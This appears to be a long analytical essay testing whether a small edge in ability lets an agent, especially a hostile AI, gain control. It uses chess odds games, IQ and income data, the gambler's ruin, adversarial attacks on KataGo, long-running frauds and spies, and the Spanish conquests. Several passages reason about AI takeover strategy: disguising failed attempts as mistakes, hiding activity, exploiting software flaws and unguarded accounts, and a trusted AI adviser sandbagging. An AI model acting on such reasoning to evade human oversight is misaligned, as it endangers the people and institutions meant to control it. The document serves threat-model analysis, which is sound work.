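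Teo tested whether models change their strategy as a game goes on. He used Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in a game where four players decide how much to put into a shared pot over ten rounds. People usually begin by giving about half their money, then give less as they see what others do. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, regardless of model size. The models also didn't give less in the last round, when generosity could no longer bring any return. An opponent who noticed this could have exploited it in every game. Newer models may behave differently, but a system that reasons well about a single decision doesn't necessarily learn well from repeated play.

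### When the arithmetic fails

All the match calculations assume that the stronger side can lose a contest and still win overall. If everything depends on one contest, a 100-point lead still leaves a 36% chance of losing. The odds are worse if the stronger side has to win several contests in a row. With a 64% chance each time, it wins five in a row only 11% of the time, compared with a 75% chance of winning a best-of-five match. An AI that people would shut down after its first failed attempt also has to win every time, unless it can make its early attempts look like ordinary mistakes.

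Luck can also decide most of the result. Suppose chance settles nine contests out of ten and the more skilled side wins the tenth. That side wins 55% of single contests, 59% of best-of-five matches and 84% of best-of-101 matches. Luck leaves the edge in place but greatly increases the number of contests needed to rely on it. Luck matters a great deal in elections, wars and the founding of companies, and few people or governments get to try any of these a hundred times.

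The calculations also treat each contest as independent, like a separate toss of a weighted coin, but real errors often have a common cause. Suppose there is a 64% chance that a bank's checks have a flaw that lets a fraudster through every time, and that without the flaw every attempt fails. The fraudster's chance of succeeding in most of 101 attempts is then still 64%, not the 99.8% it would be if the attempts were independent. Similarly, if an AI runs as a million copies with the same faults, having them all try the same thing may achieve little more than a single attempt.

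A plan that needs every step to succeed can be more likely to work when the steps share a common cause of failure. If the 2% risk at each of the 50 steps comes from a single possibility, such as the police already watching the planner, the whole plan succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 36% if the risks are independent. Ignoring what connects the steps can therefore make estimates of a long plan's chance of failure far too high or far too low.

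Finally, opponents learn. In Nagel's four groups, the middle guess fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. A guess of 22 was close to ideal at the start, but by the second round it was too high in every group. Most players still thought roughly two steps ahead, but they started from the previous round's average instead of from 50. A rival who had studied only their first guesses would soon have lost the advantage.

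A lead that fades helps much less than the steady lead in the table. If a 100-point lead halves after every ten games, the chance of winning a best-of-101 match falls from 99.8% to about 71%. That is lower than the 75% chance a steady lead gives in a best-of-five match. To benefit from a long contest, the stronger side has to keep improving about as fast as its opponents, or gain something early that they can't take back.

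## How far differences between people turn into power

People already differ in ability by much more than one step, so we can test the one-step claim against ordinary life. If an advantage in ability reliably turned into control, the most able people should have far more control than everyone else.

### Five people who seem to do magic

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* argues from five cases. Trevor Rainbolt, who guesses where photographs were taken, has recognised Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky, and Jordan from its pavement. After 20 minutes in a helicopter, Stephen Wiltshire made a nineteen-foot drawing of New York with the right number of windows and floors on every building. Magnus Carlsen can memorise a chess position in two seconds and has played ten people at once without seeing the boards. The other two, Joaquín Guzmán and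 Chris Voss, are the only ones who got their way against opponents outside a game, and the author considers their cases especially relevant to controlling AI.

Commenters doubted most of the list. One wrote that the Rainbolt video was heavily cherry-picked and that his second channel gives a fairer idea of his skill. The commenter also thought dozens of players were better than Rainbolt, who credits deliberate practice for his ability. Showing only the successes can make a modest skill look miraculous. If a player could identify the location of one blue sky in twenty, filming forty attempts would give him an 87% chance of recording at least one success.

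Another commenter thought blindfold chess was less remarkable than it looks, because strong players already have to picture positions many moves ahead. A third pointed out that anyone can match Wiltshire with a camera and Carlsen with a chess program. Even someone who could secretly do both would gain little beyond the ability to cheat in tournaments.

Voss's success may owe more to the robbers' position than to his persuasion. A commenter suggested that surrender is often the rational choice for hostage-takers surrounded by American police, since they won't be allowed to trade hostages for an escape and violence could bring death or a longer sentence. If so, Voss talked frightened, dangerous men into doing what was best for them. That is impressive, but easier than talking a guard into something that could get him fired.

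The essay's author conceded that a confined AI, unlike Guzmán, would have no money for bribes, but didn't think this would make much difference. One reader offered a better example: Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. According to the reader, he stayed in prison only because the group was planning to kill the tsar and didn't want an escape to interfere. Nechayev seems to have relied on persuasion, but he never got out of prison, where he died in 1882.

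The essay's supporters replied that each of these people is exceptional at one thing, partly because practice takes years, whereas an AI might have many such skills at once and run many copies of itself. The critics didn't really answer this. One sceptic objected that it assumes what the essay was supposed to show, as nobody had named a person who acquired several "magical" abilities. The author answered that language models already have above-average knowledge of many fields. The five cases therefore show what a person can achieve with one exceptional skill, but not what a combination of such skills would achieve.

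### What a high test score brings

Measurements of large groups avoid the problem of picking striking examples. Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130, which about 2% of people reach, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This range matches the results of Jay Zagorsky, who studied 7,403 Americans in a long-running national survey. He compared their scores on an aptitude test used by the US armed forces with their finances in 2004. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that each IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. The abstract of Zagorsky's paper, *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007), gives a slightly higher minimum of $234, after allowing for other factors.

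Zagorsky found no strong relationship between intelligence and wealth. People with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110, Scientific American reported. Among people with an IQ above 125, 11% occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky suspected that clever people saved less of their income, but he couldn't confirm this with his data. The argument that small advantages compound depends on people keeping and investing their extra income, which these people apparently didn't do. An AI seeking resources might be more disciplined about saving and investing.

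A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. In a figure published by Macmillan, the correlation between test scores and later income in Zagorsky's sample is 0.30. *Does High IQ Actually Correlate With Higher Salary After Age 30?* (2026), an article from the commercial testing site RIOT IQ, cites an analysis by Strenze that combined many earlier studies and found correlations of 0.23 for income and 0.56 for education. The article also gives 0.51 for job performance, which is probably too high, since Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2022 and estimated 0.31.

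The table converts these correlations into contests between a person with an IQ of 130 and a person with an IQ of 100. The calculation assumes that scores and results, or ranks converted to the same scale, follow a bell curve.

| Result | Correlation | Share of differences that scores account for | Chance that the person with 130 does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, combined studies | 0.23 | 5% | 63% |
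| Income, Zagorsky's sample | 0.30 | 9% | 67% |
| Job performance, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 10% | 68% |
| Job performance, older estimate | 0.51 | 26% | 80% |
| Education | 0.56 | 31% | 83% |

A 67% chance corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. The person with an IQ of 130 is far ahead on the test but has only a small advantage in the competition for income.

Ability varies enormously in chess, at least, so Grace doubts the objection that people are too similar for their differences to reveal much. The best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which means odds of 100,000 to 1 in the better player's favor. She also cites rough guesses that an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. A stronger objection is that an intelligence test may not measure operational skill.

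### How clever are the people at the top?

In one Swedish study, the link between cognitive ability and pay was weaker among top earners than among people who earned less. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the military test scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average stayed about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115, and the top 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that the study also found no relation between cognitive ability and differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament.

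The researchers attribute the plateau to family background and luck. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the mathematical models behind this idea, which Denrell and Liu published in 2012. In one, each success makes the next more likely. Very skilled people do well, but they are rare, and they gain less from a lucky start because they would have succeeded anyway. Moderately skilled people are much more common, and the lucky ones dominate the very top. Beyond a certain point, greater success can therefore indicate less skill.

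Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are highly skilled. Each of them has a 10% chance of spectacular success, while everyone else has a 1% chance. About 10 of the highly skilled people and 99 of the others will succeed. Only about one in eleven of the successful people will be highly skilled, even though skill makes success ten times as likely.

It is uncertain whether ability levels off among the highest earners, because other Nordic countries show the opposite. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö used similar records for men in Finland and found that average ability rose more and more steeply towards the top. Of the best-paid 1% of men, 29% were in the highest of nine bands of test scores. A later study of over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway found the same shape, according to its abstract, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters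 more at the very top* (2024). Some high scorers earned very little, but almost none of the lowest scorers were among the top earners. Terviö called the difference between his early results and the Swedish ones a mystery.

The disagreement matters less for the one-step claim than it first seems to, because in all three countries the typical top earner is clearly brighter than average but not a genius. In Finland and Norway, the best-paid 1% scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. Reasonable ability seems almost necessary for the highest earnings, but it is far from enough to guarantee them.

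Terviö also had scores from a 218-question personality test that covered qualities such as self-confidence and the motivation to lead. These scores rose with earnings in much the same way as the cognitive scores, although the correlation between the two tests was only 0.41. An AI with an edge in reasoning alone would lack some of what helps people get ahead.

Ability makes more difference in research and invention. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed over 5,000 exceptionally able Americans identified between 1972 and 1997. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises results for people in the top 1% of ability. About 20% of the lowest quarter of this group earned a doctorate, compared with 32% of the highest quarter and 1% of the general population. In the lowest quarter, 0.4% got a permanent post at one of the fifty best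 American universities, compared with 3% in the highest. Patents were held by 3.8% of the lowest quarter, 7.5% of the highest, and 19% of a group selected as the top one in 10,000. In Finland, about 7% of men with the best score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

These figures indicate that extra ability still matters among people who are already very clever. But 97% of the highest quarter did not get one of those university posts, and a patent or a professorship gives little control over other people. The young people may also have differed in their interests and schooling. The results show that high ability helps with difficult intellectual work, but they give little reason to expect it to put someone in charge.

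### Small differences and large rewards

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how people of almost equal talent can earn vastly different amounts. Lesser talent is often a poor substitute for greater talent, since listening to several mediocre singers doesn't add up to one outstanding performance. The best singer can also reach a much bigger audience with little extra effort, because making a recording takes the same work whether a thousand people buy it or a million.

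A simplified version of Rosen's model shows how this magnifies small differences. A listener pays the ticket price, *p*, and also gives up time and trouble worth a fixed amount, *s*. If listeners can choose freely among singers, the total cost per unit of talent, *v*, has to be the same for all of them:

(*p* + *s*) / talent = *v*, so *p* = *v* × talent − *s*

Suppose *v* is $1 and *s* is $90. A singer with 100 units of talent can charge $10, one with 101 can charge $11, and one with 110 can charge $20. The better singers also choose to perform for more people. If the cost of adding one more listener rises in proportion to the size of the audience, the audience grows in proportion to the price, and profit grows with the square of the price. The singer with 1% more talent then earns 21% more, and the one with 10% more talent earns four times as much.

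Rosen's account of superstars supports the premise that a slightly better performance can bring a much larger reward, so huge rewards are poor evidence of huge differences in ability. But his superstars depend on customers who are free to go elsewhere. A singer can be famous enough to fill a stadium and still have little control over what the audience does.

The model also helps explain a pattern Grace noticed. Many people who become very successful through their mental abilities do so by displaying them, as writers, actors and comedians do. Scientists and engineers use theirs to make decisions about the world, but less often become rich and famous. Grace thinks that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it that way should pay at least as well as showing it off, though she allows that the difference may depend on which fields give most of the rewards to the winner. In Rosen's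 terms, a comedian can sell the same joke to millions of people, while an engineer's good decision may improve only one factory.

AI could remove that limit, since a company can sell the same system's decisions to millions of customers. If they all preferred the slightly better system, it could end up advising most of them. Its owner would get the money, but the system would influence far more decisions than any human expert does.

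### Three long deceptions

Rosen's superstars compete in public, but an AI working against people would probably have to hide what it was doing. People have sometimes kept up deceptions for decades, usually without being extraordinarily intelligent.

Bernard Madoff, a respected New York financier, ran a fraud from at least the early 1990s until 2008. He claimed to invest his clients' money in shares and options, but he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. His staff looked up past prices and invented trades that would have produced the returns he wanted. Faking the trades took patience and some knowledge of what a genuine account statement looks like. Madoff reported steady returns instead of spectacular ones, discouraged questions and used a tiny accounting firm that didn't do real audits.

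Other people could see through the fraud. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, suspected it within minutes of examining Madoff's results, and from 2000 on he repeatedly warned the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He pointed out, for example, that the options market was too small for the trades Madoff claimed to be making. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had never properly checked with an independent party whether the trades had taken place. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house, which would have had records of real trades, and expected them to catch him within days, but they didn't follow it up. The fraud collapsed only when the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion that he didn't have.

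Robert Hanssen, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. He hid his name from the Russians, left documents at agreed places instead of meeting anyone, and searched the FBI's own computers for signs that he was under suspicion. But he was also careless, putting much of the money in a savings account in his own name and making computer searches that would have been hard to explain if anyone had routinely checked them. In 2003, the US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that he had lasted so long because of the FBI's weak internal security, not because he was a master spy. Investigators spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. They identified the spy only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

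Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. When he asked his Soviet contacts how to prepare for one, they advised him to get a good night's sleep and relax. He bought a $540,000 house with cash on a government salary. Colleagues helped catch him by comparing the dates of his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

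These cases support part of the one-step claim, because the three men deceived powerful organisations for years with only ordinary care. But most of their advantage came from their positions. All three had earned trust before they abused it, and they knew what the people checking on them usually looked at. A cleverer outsider would have found the deception much harder. None of the three achieved a decisive outcome for himself, although some of the Soviet officials whom Hanssen and Ames betrayed were executed.

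Lists of famous deceivers are also misleading about how often deception works. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people attempt a fraud and each has a 10% chance of exposure every year. About 120 of them will last twenty years through luck alone, and people are more likely to write books about them than about the 100 who were exposed in the first year. But the lists also leave out deceivers who are never caught, so they don't show that deception always ends in exposure, even if every famous case did. Such lists can show that long deceptions are possible, but not how likely they are or how much skill they usually take.

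### How much better could anyone be?

The investigators in these cases had jobs in which it is hard to become an expert. Sotala reviews research on human expertise and finds that experts mainly learn to recognise patterns and use them to judge what to expect and do. In one example, a firefighter ordered his crew out of a burning house shortly before the floor collapsed. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview, he recalled that the fire had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and that water hadn't affected it. The fire was actually in a basement he didn't know existed.

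People can learn such patterns only if the patterns exist and they find out when they are wrong. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants and chess masters perform well. The experts who perform badly include intelligence analysts, personnel selectors, parole officers, stockbrokers and people who judge lie-detector tests. An intelligence analyst may face a different problem every time and never learn whether the answer was right.

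Many of the occupations in the second group involve judging whom to trust or what an opponent is planning, which would be central to stopping a hostile AI. If people do poorly in them because the events are unpredictable, AI will do badly too, and there is little headroom, or room to do better than the best people. But if the problem is that people get too little feedback, a system that could study millions of past cases might do much better. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and tools, so experts may also improve in other fields where they now do poorly.

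Forecasts of world events give some idea of how much better than ordinary experts people can be. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, measured errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. In its first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. They broke questions into parts, considered many possible causes and distinguished between probabilities as close as 3% and 4%. Accuracy still fell towards chance for events three to five years away.

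Sotala thinks AI could go further than people, because human mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, while a computer can keep track of many more. He also argues that human intelligence is limited by things like the size of the birth canal and the energy the brain needs. It would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these limits allow. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but we can't infer from it how much there is in any particular task.

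An AI may learn to deal with people more slowly than it learns a game like Go, because it can simulate the rules of Go perfectly but needs outside evidence to check its model of people. Sotala suggests that AI could use the enormous record of conversations online. That would help, but the record shows only how people responded to what somebody actually said, not how a suspicious official would have responded to a different approach.

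Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan for conquering the world that covered every possibility, but that an AI might still adapt to events faster than its opponents. This supports the reply to Barak and Edelman that an AI may not need a long-range plan.

### Which contests turn ability into power

Ability matters most when the quality of the work decides the result and the winner can use one success many times. Examples include inventing something, finding a flaw in widely used software, and deceiving an organisation from the inside when it seldom checks its own people. In these contests, a small lead can have large effects, and the loser may not know there is a contest.

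An advantage counts for less when other people decide who wins. Voters, employers and investors also care about trust, familiarity and connections, and they can change their minds. Grace notes that elected representatives are smarter than average, but only slightly. War lies somewhere in between. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala discusses, grouped it with poker as an activity in which good decisions reliably improve the odds but luck still matters a great deal. A better general wins more often, but he may not survive enough battles to benefit.

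The evidence about people counts against the claim that a lead in ability usually turns into control. It is weaker evidence about an AI that wants control, because most clever people pursue other goals. Such an AI could also choose where to compete, looking for software flaws and unguarded accounts while avoiding elections and open battles. Its chances would then depend on how much power people had left exposed to those methods.

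## Whether resources, numbers and tools make up for less skill

Even an AI that chose its contests well would probably start with far less money, equipment and help than the people it opposed. Probability theory has a simple model of such a contest, the gambler's ruin, in which a skilled player with little money bets against a less skilled player with a lot.

### A small edge and a small purse

The players bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. The skilled player's chance of winning it all is:

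P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

Here *p* is her chance of winning each bet, *q* is her chance of losing it (1 − *p*), *i* is the number of units she starts with, and *N* is the total number of units the two players have.

The formula follows from the two possible results of a bet, which takes her from *i* units to either *i* + 1 or *i* − 1. Her chance of final victory is therefore the average of her chances at those two points, weighted by *p* and *q*. This means each extra unit raises her chance by *q*/*p* times as much as the unit before it. If she wins more than half her bets, *q*/*p* is less than 1, so her first few units raise her chance a lot and later ones add very little. In a fair game, every unit raises her chance equally, so her chance is *i*/*N*.

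A player who holds 10% of all the money wins everything 10% of the time in a fair game. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, she wins everything 87% of the time if her money covers ten bets, but only 21% of the time if it covers one. The table shows how her chances change with her edge and the size of the bets when she starts with 10% of the money.

| Chance of winning each bet | Her money covers 1 bet | 10 bets | 100 bets |
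|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 12% | 34% | 98% |
| 55% | 21% | 87% | over 99.99% |

As long as the bets stay small, the opponent's extra wealth matters little. A player who starts with ten units, bets one at a time and has a 55% chance of winning each bet would win everything 87% of the time against someone a thousand times richer. Wealth helps the opponent only if he can raise the stakes, so he does better to force a few large contests, while a skilled but poor player needs many small ones. An AI that took small sums from thousands of companies would be making small bets. A government that found the AI's computers and tried to shut them all down at once would be forcing it to stake everything.

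Small bets make the game longer, though. The 55% player with ten units needs about 770 bets on average to finish the game, compared with 11 if she starts with one unit. The 51% player with 100 units needs about 44,000. In a game that long, real opponents could study her methods or stop betting, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula also assumes that being poor doesn't lower her chance of winning each bet, but it often does, for example when someone goes to court without a lawyer.

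### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long tested how much skill can make up for fewer resources by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts without one of the pieces. On their website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use these odds to measure the gap between two minds. They say Magnus Carlsen could start without a rook against most people and probably still win.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment in which a modest amateur played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Stockfish started without its queen, and its superhuman skill was not enough to beat him reliably. Readers objected that it was the wrong engine for the test. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a weaker player would fall into.

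Programmers have since adapted Leela, a free engine, to play with a handicap against people who make mistakes. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) mentions earlier official matches between engines and grandmasters. The best result among them was by the engine Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 when playing without a knight. Leela has done much better, as these results from 2025 and 2026 show. A slow game can last for hours, a blitz game gives each player a few minutes, and a bullet game gives even less.

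| Leela starts without | Opponents | Speed | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | Blitz | 88% |
| A rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 68% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 75% |
| A rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | Slow | 71% |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Blitz | 41% |
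| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet | 50% |

The slow games are the most impressive. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela started without one of its rooks and won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Everyone who beat it at rook odds played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

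Nakamura's results come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). In March 2026, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds-playing versions of Leela, also offered $300 to the first strong player to win a 30-game blitz match with a queen against a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Xiong collected the prize. He won 20–14 overall, after losing more games than he won on the first day.

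Blitz games make the engine look stronger, but they are still some evidence. A critic in the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) overstated the problem by saying that the results prove nothing because people make careless mistakes at that speed. Leela Chess Zero estimates that when the engine starts without a rook, playing slowly instead of at blitz speed is worth about 600 Elo points to people. Awonder Liang, a grandmaster, won none of his ten blitz games with an extra knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Joel Benjamin, another grandmaster, had the same advantage in slow games in January 2025. He was leading 4–3 with one game left, so he was sure of at least a draw in the match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). People with more resources than an AI would similarly gain from anything that gave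 them time to think, such as a mandatory delay on large bank transfers.

These results support the view that a large gap in skill can overcome a serious shortage of resources, but they give much less support to the one-step claim. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2600 would break even with Leela if it started without a knight, and one rated about 2400 would break even if it started without a rook. If the best engines are rated around 3600, a missing knight cancels a lead of roughly 1,000 points, which in an ordinary game would mean odds of more than 300 to 1. He values a pawn at about a third of a knight, so a player with a lead of only 100 points would probably lose the advantage by giving up even one pawn.

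### Playing with an extra rook

The odds games also suggest how the side with more resources should play. Kaufman explains that an odds-playing engine avoids even exchanges, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. It keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes. The people who beat Leela in Jerusalem instead simplified into endings where their extra material would win. Similarly, a company that suspects a clever intruder in its network may do better to disconnect most of its machines than to keep trying to outguess the intruder on all of them.

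Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who posted his games in Kaufman's discussion, used an even simpler method. He blocked the position with pawns, then moved his king back and forth until the game was a draw. In 14 blitz games with an extra rook, he drew five and lost nine. A draw is a poor result for a player who starts with an extra rook, but the equivalent would be excellent for people who only need to keep what they already control.

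Readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out several ways chess is a poor model of a struggle with AI. One wrote that a clever agent with few resources would avoid an open fight and build strength in secret, as the AIs do in Karnofsky's scenario, but the rules of chess don't allow that. Another noted that a fast chess player gains little because he has to wait for his opponent to move, whereas a fast AI could act a thousand times while people were deciding what to do.

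People can also act outside the rules. One reader thought Nazi Germany's forgery of British banknotes in the Second World War could have wrecked Britain's economy if the Germans had pushed it further. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth, then issued notes that were harder to forge. The richer side can often cancel a bet it has lost, especially if it also runs the courts. That makes early, visible winnings less useful to an AI than they would be in the gambler's ruin.

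### People and engines on the same team

The odds matches banned outside help, but people facing a hostile AI would have AI of their own, as Barak and Edelman emphasise. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament where competitors could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Garry Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good method could beat strong players with a machine and a worse method.

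The human contribution shrank as engines improved, but nobody has established exactly when it disappeared. Arbital puts it at about 2016. It may have lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes players researching openings with their engines and calls such a player a "centaur". According to a participant in the discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, all the top players now use engines. Another participant recalled a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

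With so many draws, it's impossible to tell from the results whether the people contribute anything. There may be so little room left to improve at chess that two good engines nearly always draw, whoever operates them. Some players report that people still win games in the earlier rounds of correspondence championships, where everyone has the same engines but the people are weaker. If so, human judgement may still matter slightly when there is enough time to use it.

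The draws in correspondence chess are more encouraging for people with AI than the fate of the centaurs. A correspondence player who is weaker than an engine can still hold out against it by using an equally good engine himself. People with a capable AI could do the same, but they would have to trust it. Unlike a chess engine, an AI adviser might share the hostile AI's aims and lose on purpose, or it might have the same faults. People would also have to let their AI act quickly. Requiring a person to approve every step might be harmless in a court case but disastrous during an attack on a computer network.

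If the trusted AI is slightly less skilled than the hostile one, the question is again whether a small advantage is enough to win, now between two AIs. But the trusted AI could have far more computers, which it could use to check its work or watch many places at once. The gambler's ruin problem suggests that it should use these extra resources to force a decisive contest early, before the hostile AI's small advantage adds up. Extra resources help less against a long series of thefts that nobody connects with one another.

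### A champion with a blind spot

An opponent with a nearly perfect record can still have a weakness that someone can exploit repeatedly. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. One early method tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, and some Go players dismissed this as a technicality of the scoring rules.

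The researchers' later attack, reported in 2022 and 2023, was harder to dismiss. Their program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat it at ordinary Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

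By the Elo formula, such a score implies a lead of about 460 points over a program that could beat the best players in the world. But the formula assumes that playing strength lies on a single scale, whereas here KataGo beat human experts, the attacking program beat KataGo, and human amateurs beat the attacking program. A rating is an average over the opponents a player meets, and few of KataGo's opponents had tried to build that ring. A highly rated player can therefore have a weakness that an opponent who looks for it can exploit in almost every game.

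KataGo's developers started training it on examples of the trick. In 2024, a team including several of the same researchers tested three defences: this extra training, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network with a different design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of their games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with variations on the ring. These results may not hold for later Go programs, but they show how hard it was to repair a weakness even after it was known.

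The attack was simple to use, but the researchers' program needed an enormous number of practice games against KataGo to find it. Losing those games only used up computing time. People with AI could search for a hostile AI's weaknesses in the same way if they had a copy of it, or something similar, to practise on. One good trick might then be enough, especially against a million copies with the same flaw. But if they had to experiment on the real opponent, their early failures could do them harm and would alert it to what they were trying to do.

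Banks and governments use a lot of the same commercial software, so an AI could also search for attacks by practising on its own copies of that software until it found one that worked. It couldn't practise on people in the same way, so people have most reason to fear its hidden tricks where their defences are standardised.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

In war, doubling an army's size can more than double its strength. The engineer Frederick Lanchester calculated in 1916 that when every soldier can fire at every enemy, an army's strength grows with the square of its size. A force outnumbered ten to one would then need soldiers a hundred times as effective to match its enemy. In hand-to-hand fighting at a narrow gate, where only the front ranks meet, ten times would be enough. Yet some very small forces have taken over much larger societies.

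In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, uses three conquests to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had taken several important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

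Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the invaders' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and the training to use them would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice at conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports along the African coast for more than a century. This advantage would come from experience rather than intelligence, but he suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits.

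Historians give local people much more of the credit. Carballo (2021) argues in *Native conquistadors* that the invasion of Mexico would have been impossible without groups such as the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. These groups gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards were about 1% of their side, which may have been as large as the army defending the city.

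Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. One of the historians, Matthew Restall, now regrets writing of "native allies", because local leaders often took the Spaniards as allies rather than the other way around. Another, Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. On that view, the Tlaxcaltecs used Cortés at least as much as he used them.

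Disease also helped the invaders. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlan, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook account, rates it as important to the Spanish victory as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replied to similar objections that the disease reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had made much of his progress, that it also struck his allies, and that it played no part in the Portuguese victories. In the Portuguese case, though, Afonso had better ships than his opponents and wanted only ports, which an empire could survive losing. In Peru, Pizarro arrived during a civil war and an epidemic. Kokotajlo accepts that if disease was important, the lesson would be that a moderate advantage can succeed when combined with general chaos.

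Scholars still dispute how much the weapons mattered. Mikecz (2026) argues in *Re-Visualizing History* that horses were the Spaniards' only clear military advantage, and that the Incas learned to deal with them. In 1536 the Inca ruler Manqo Inka besieged about 200 Spaniards and their thousands of local allies in Cusco. His soldiers dug holes in the streets, flooded them and put up barricades, so the Spaniards had to dismount. His armies also wiped out four Spanish expeditions in a row and chased a fifth back to Lima. But he took neither Cusco nor Lima, and the Spaniards stayed in power. The Incas had adapted within about four years, but by then the invaders had a capital, reinforcements and many local supporters.

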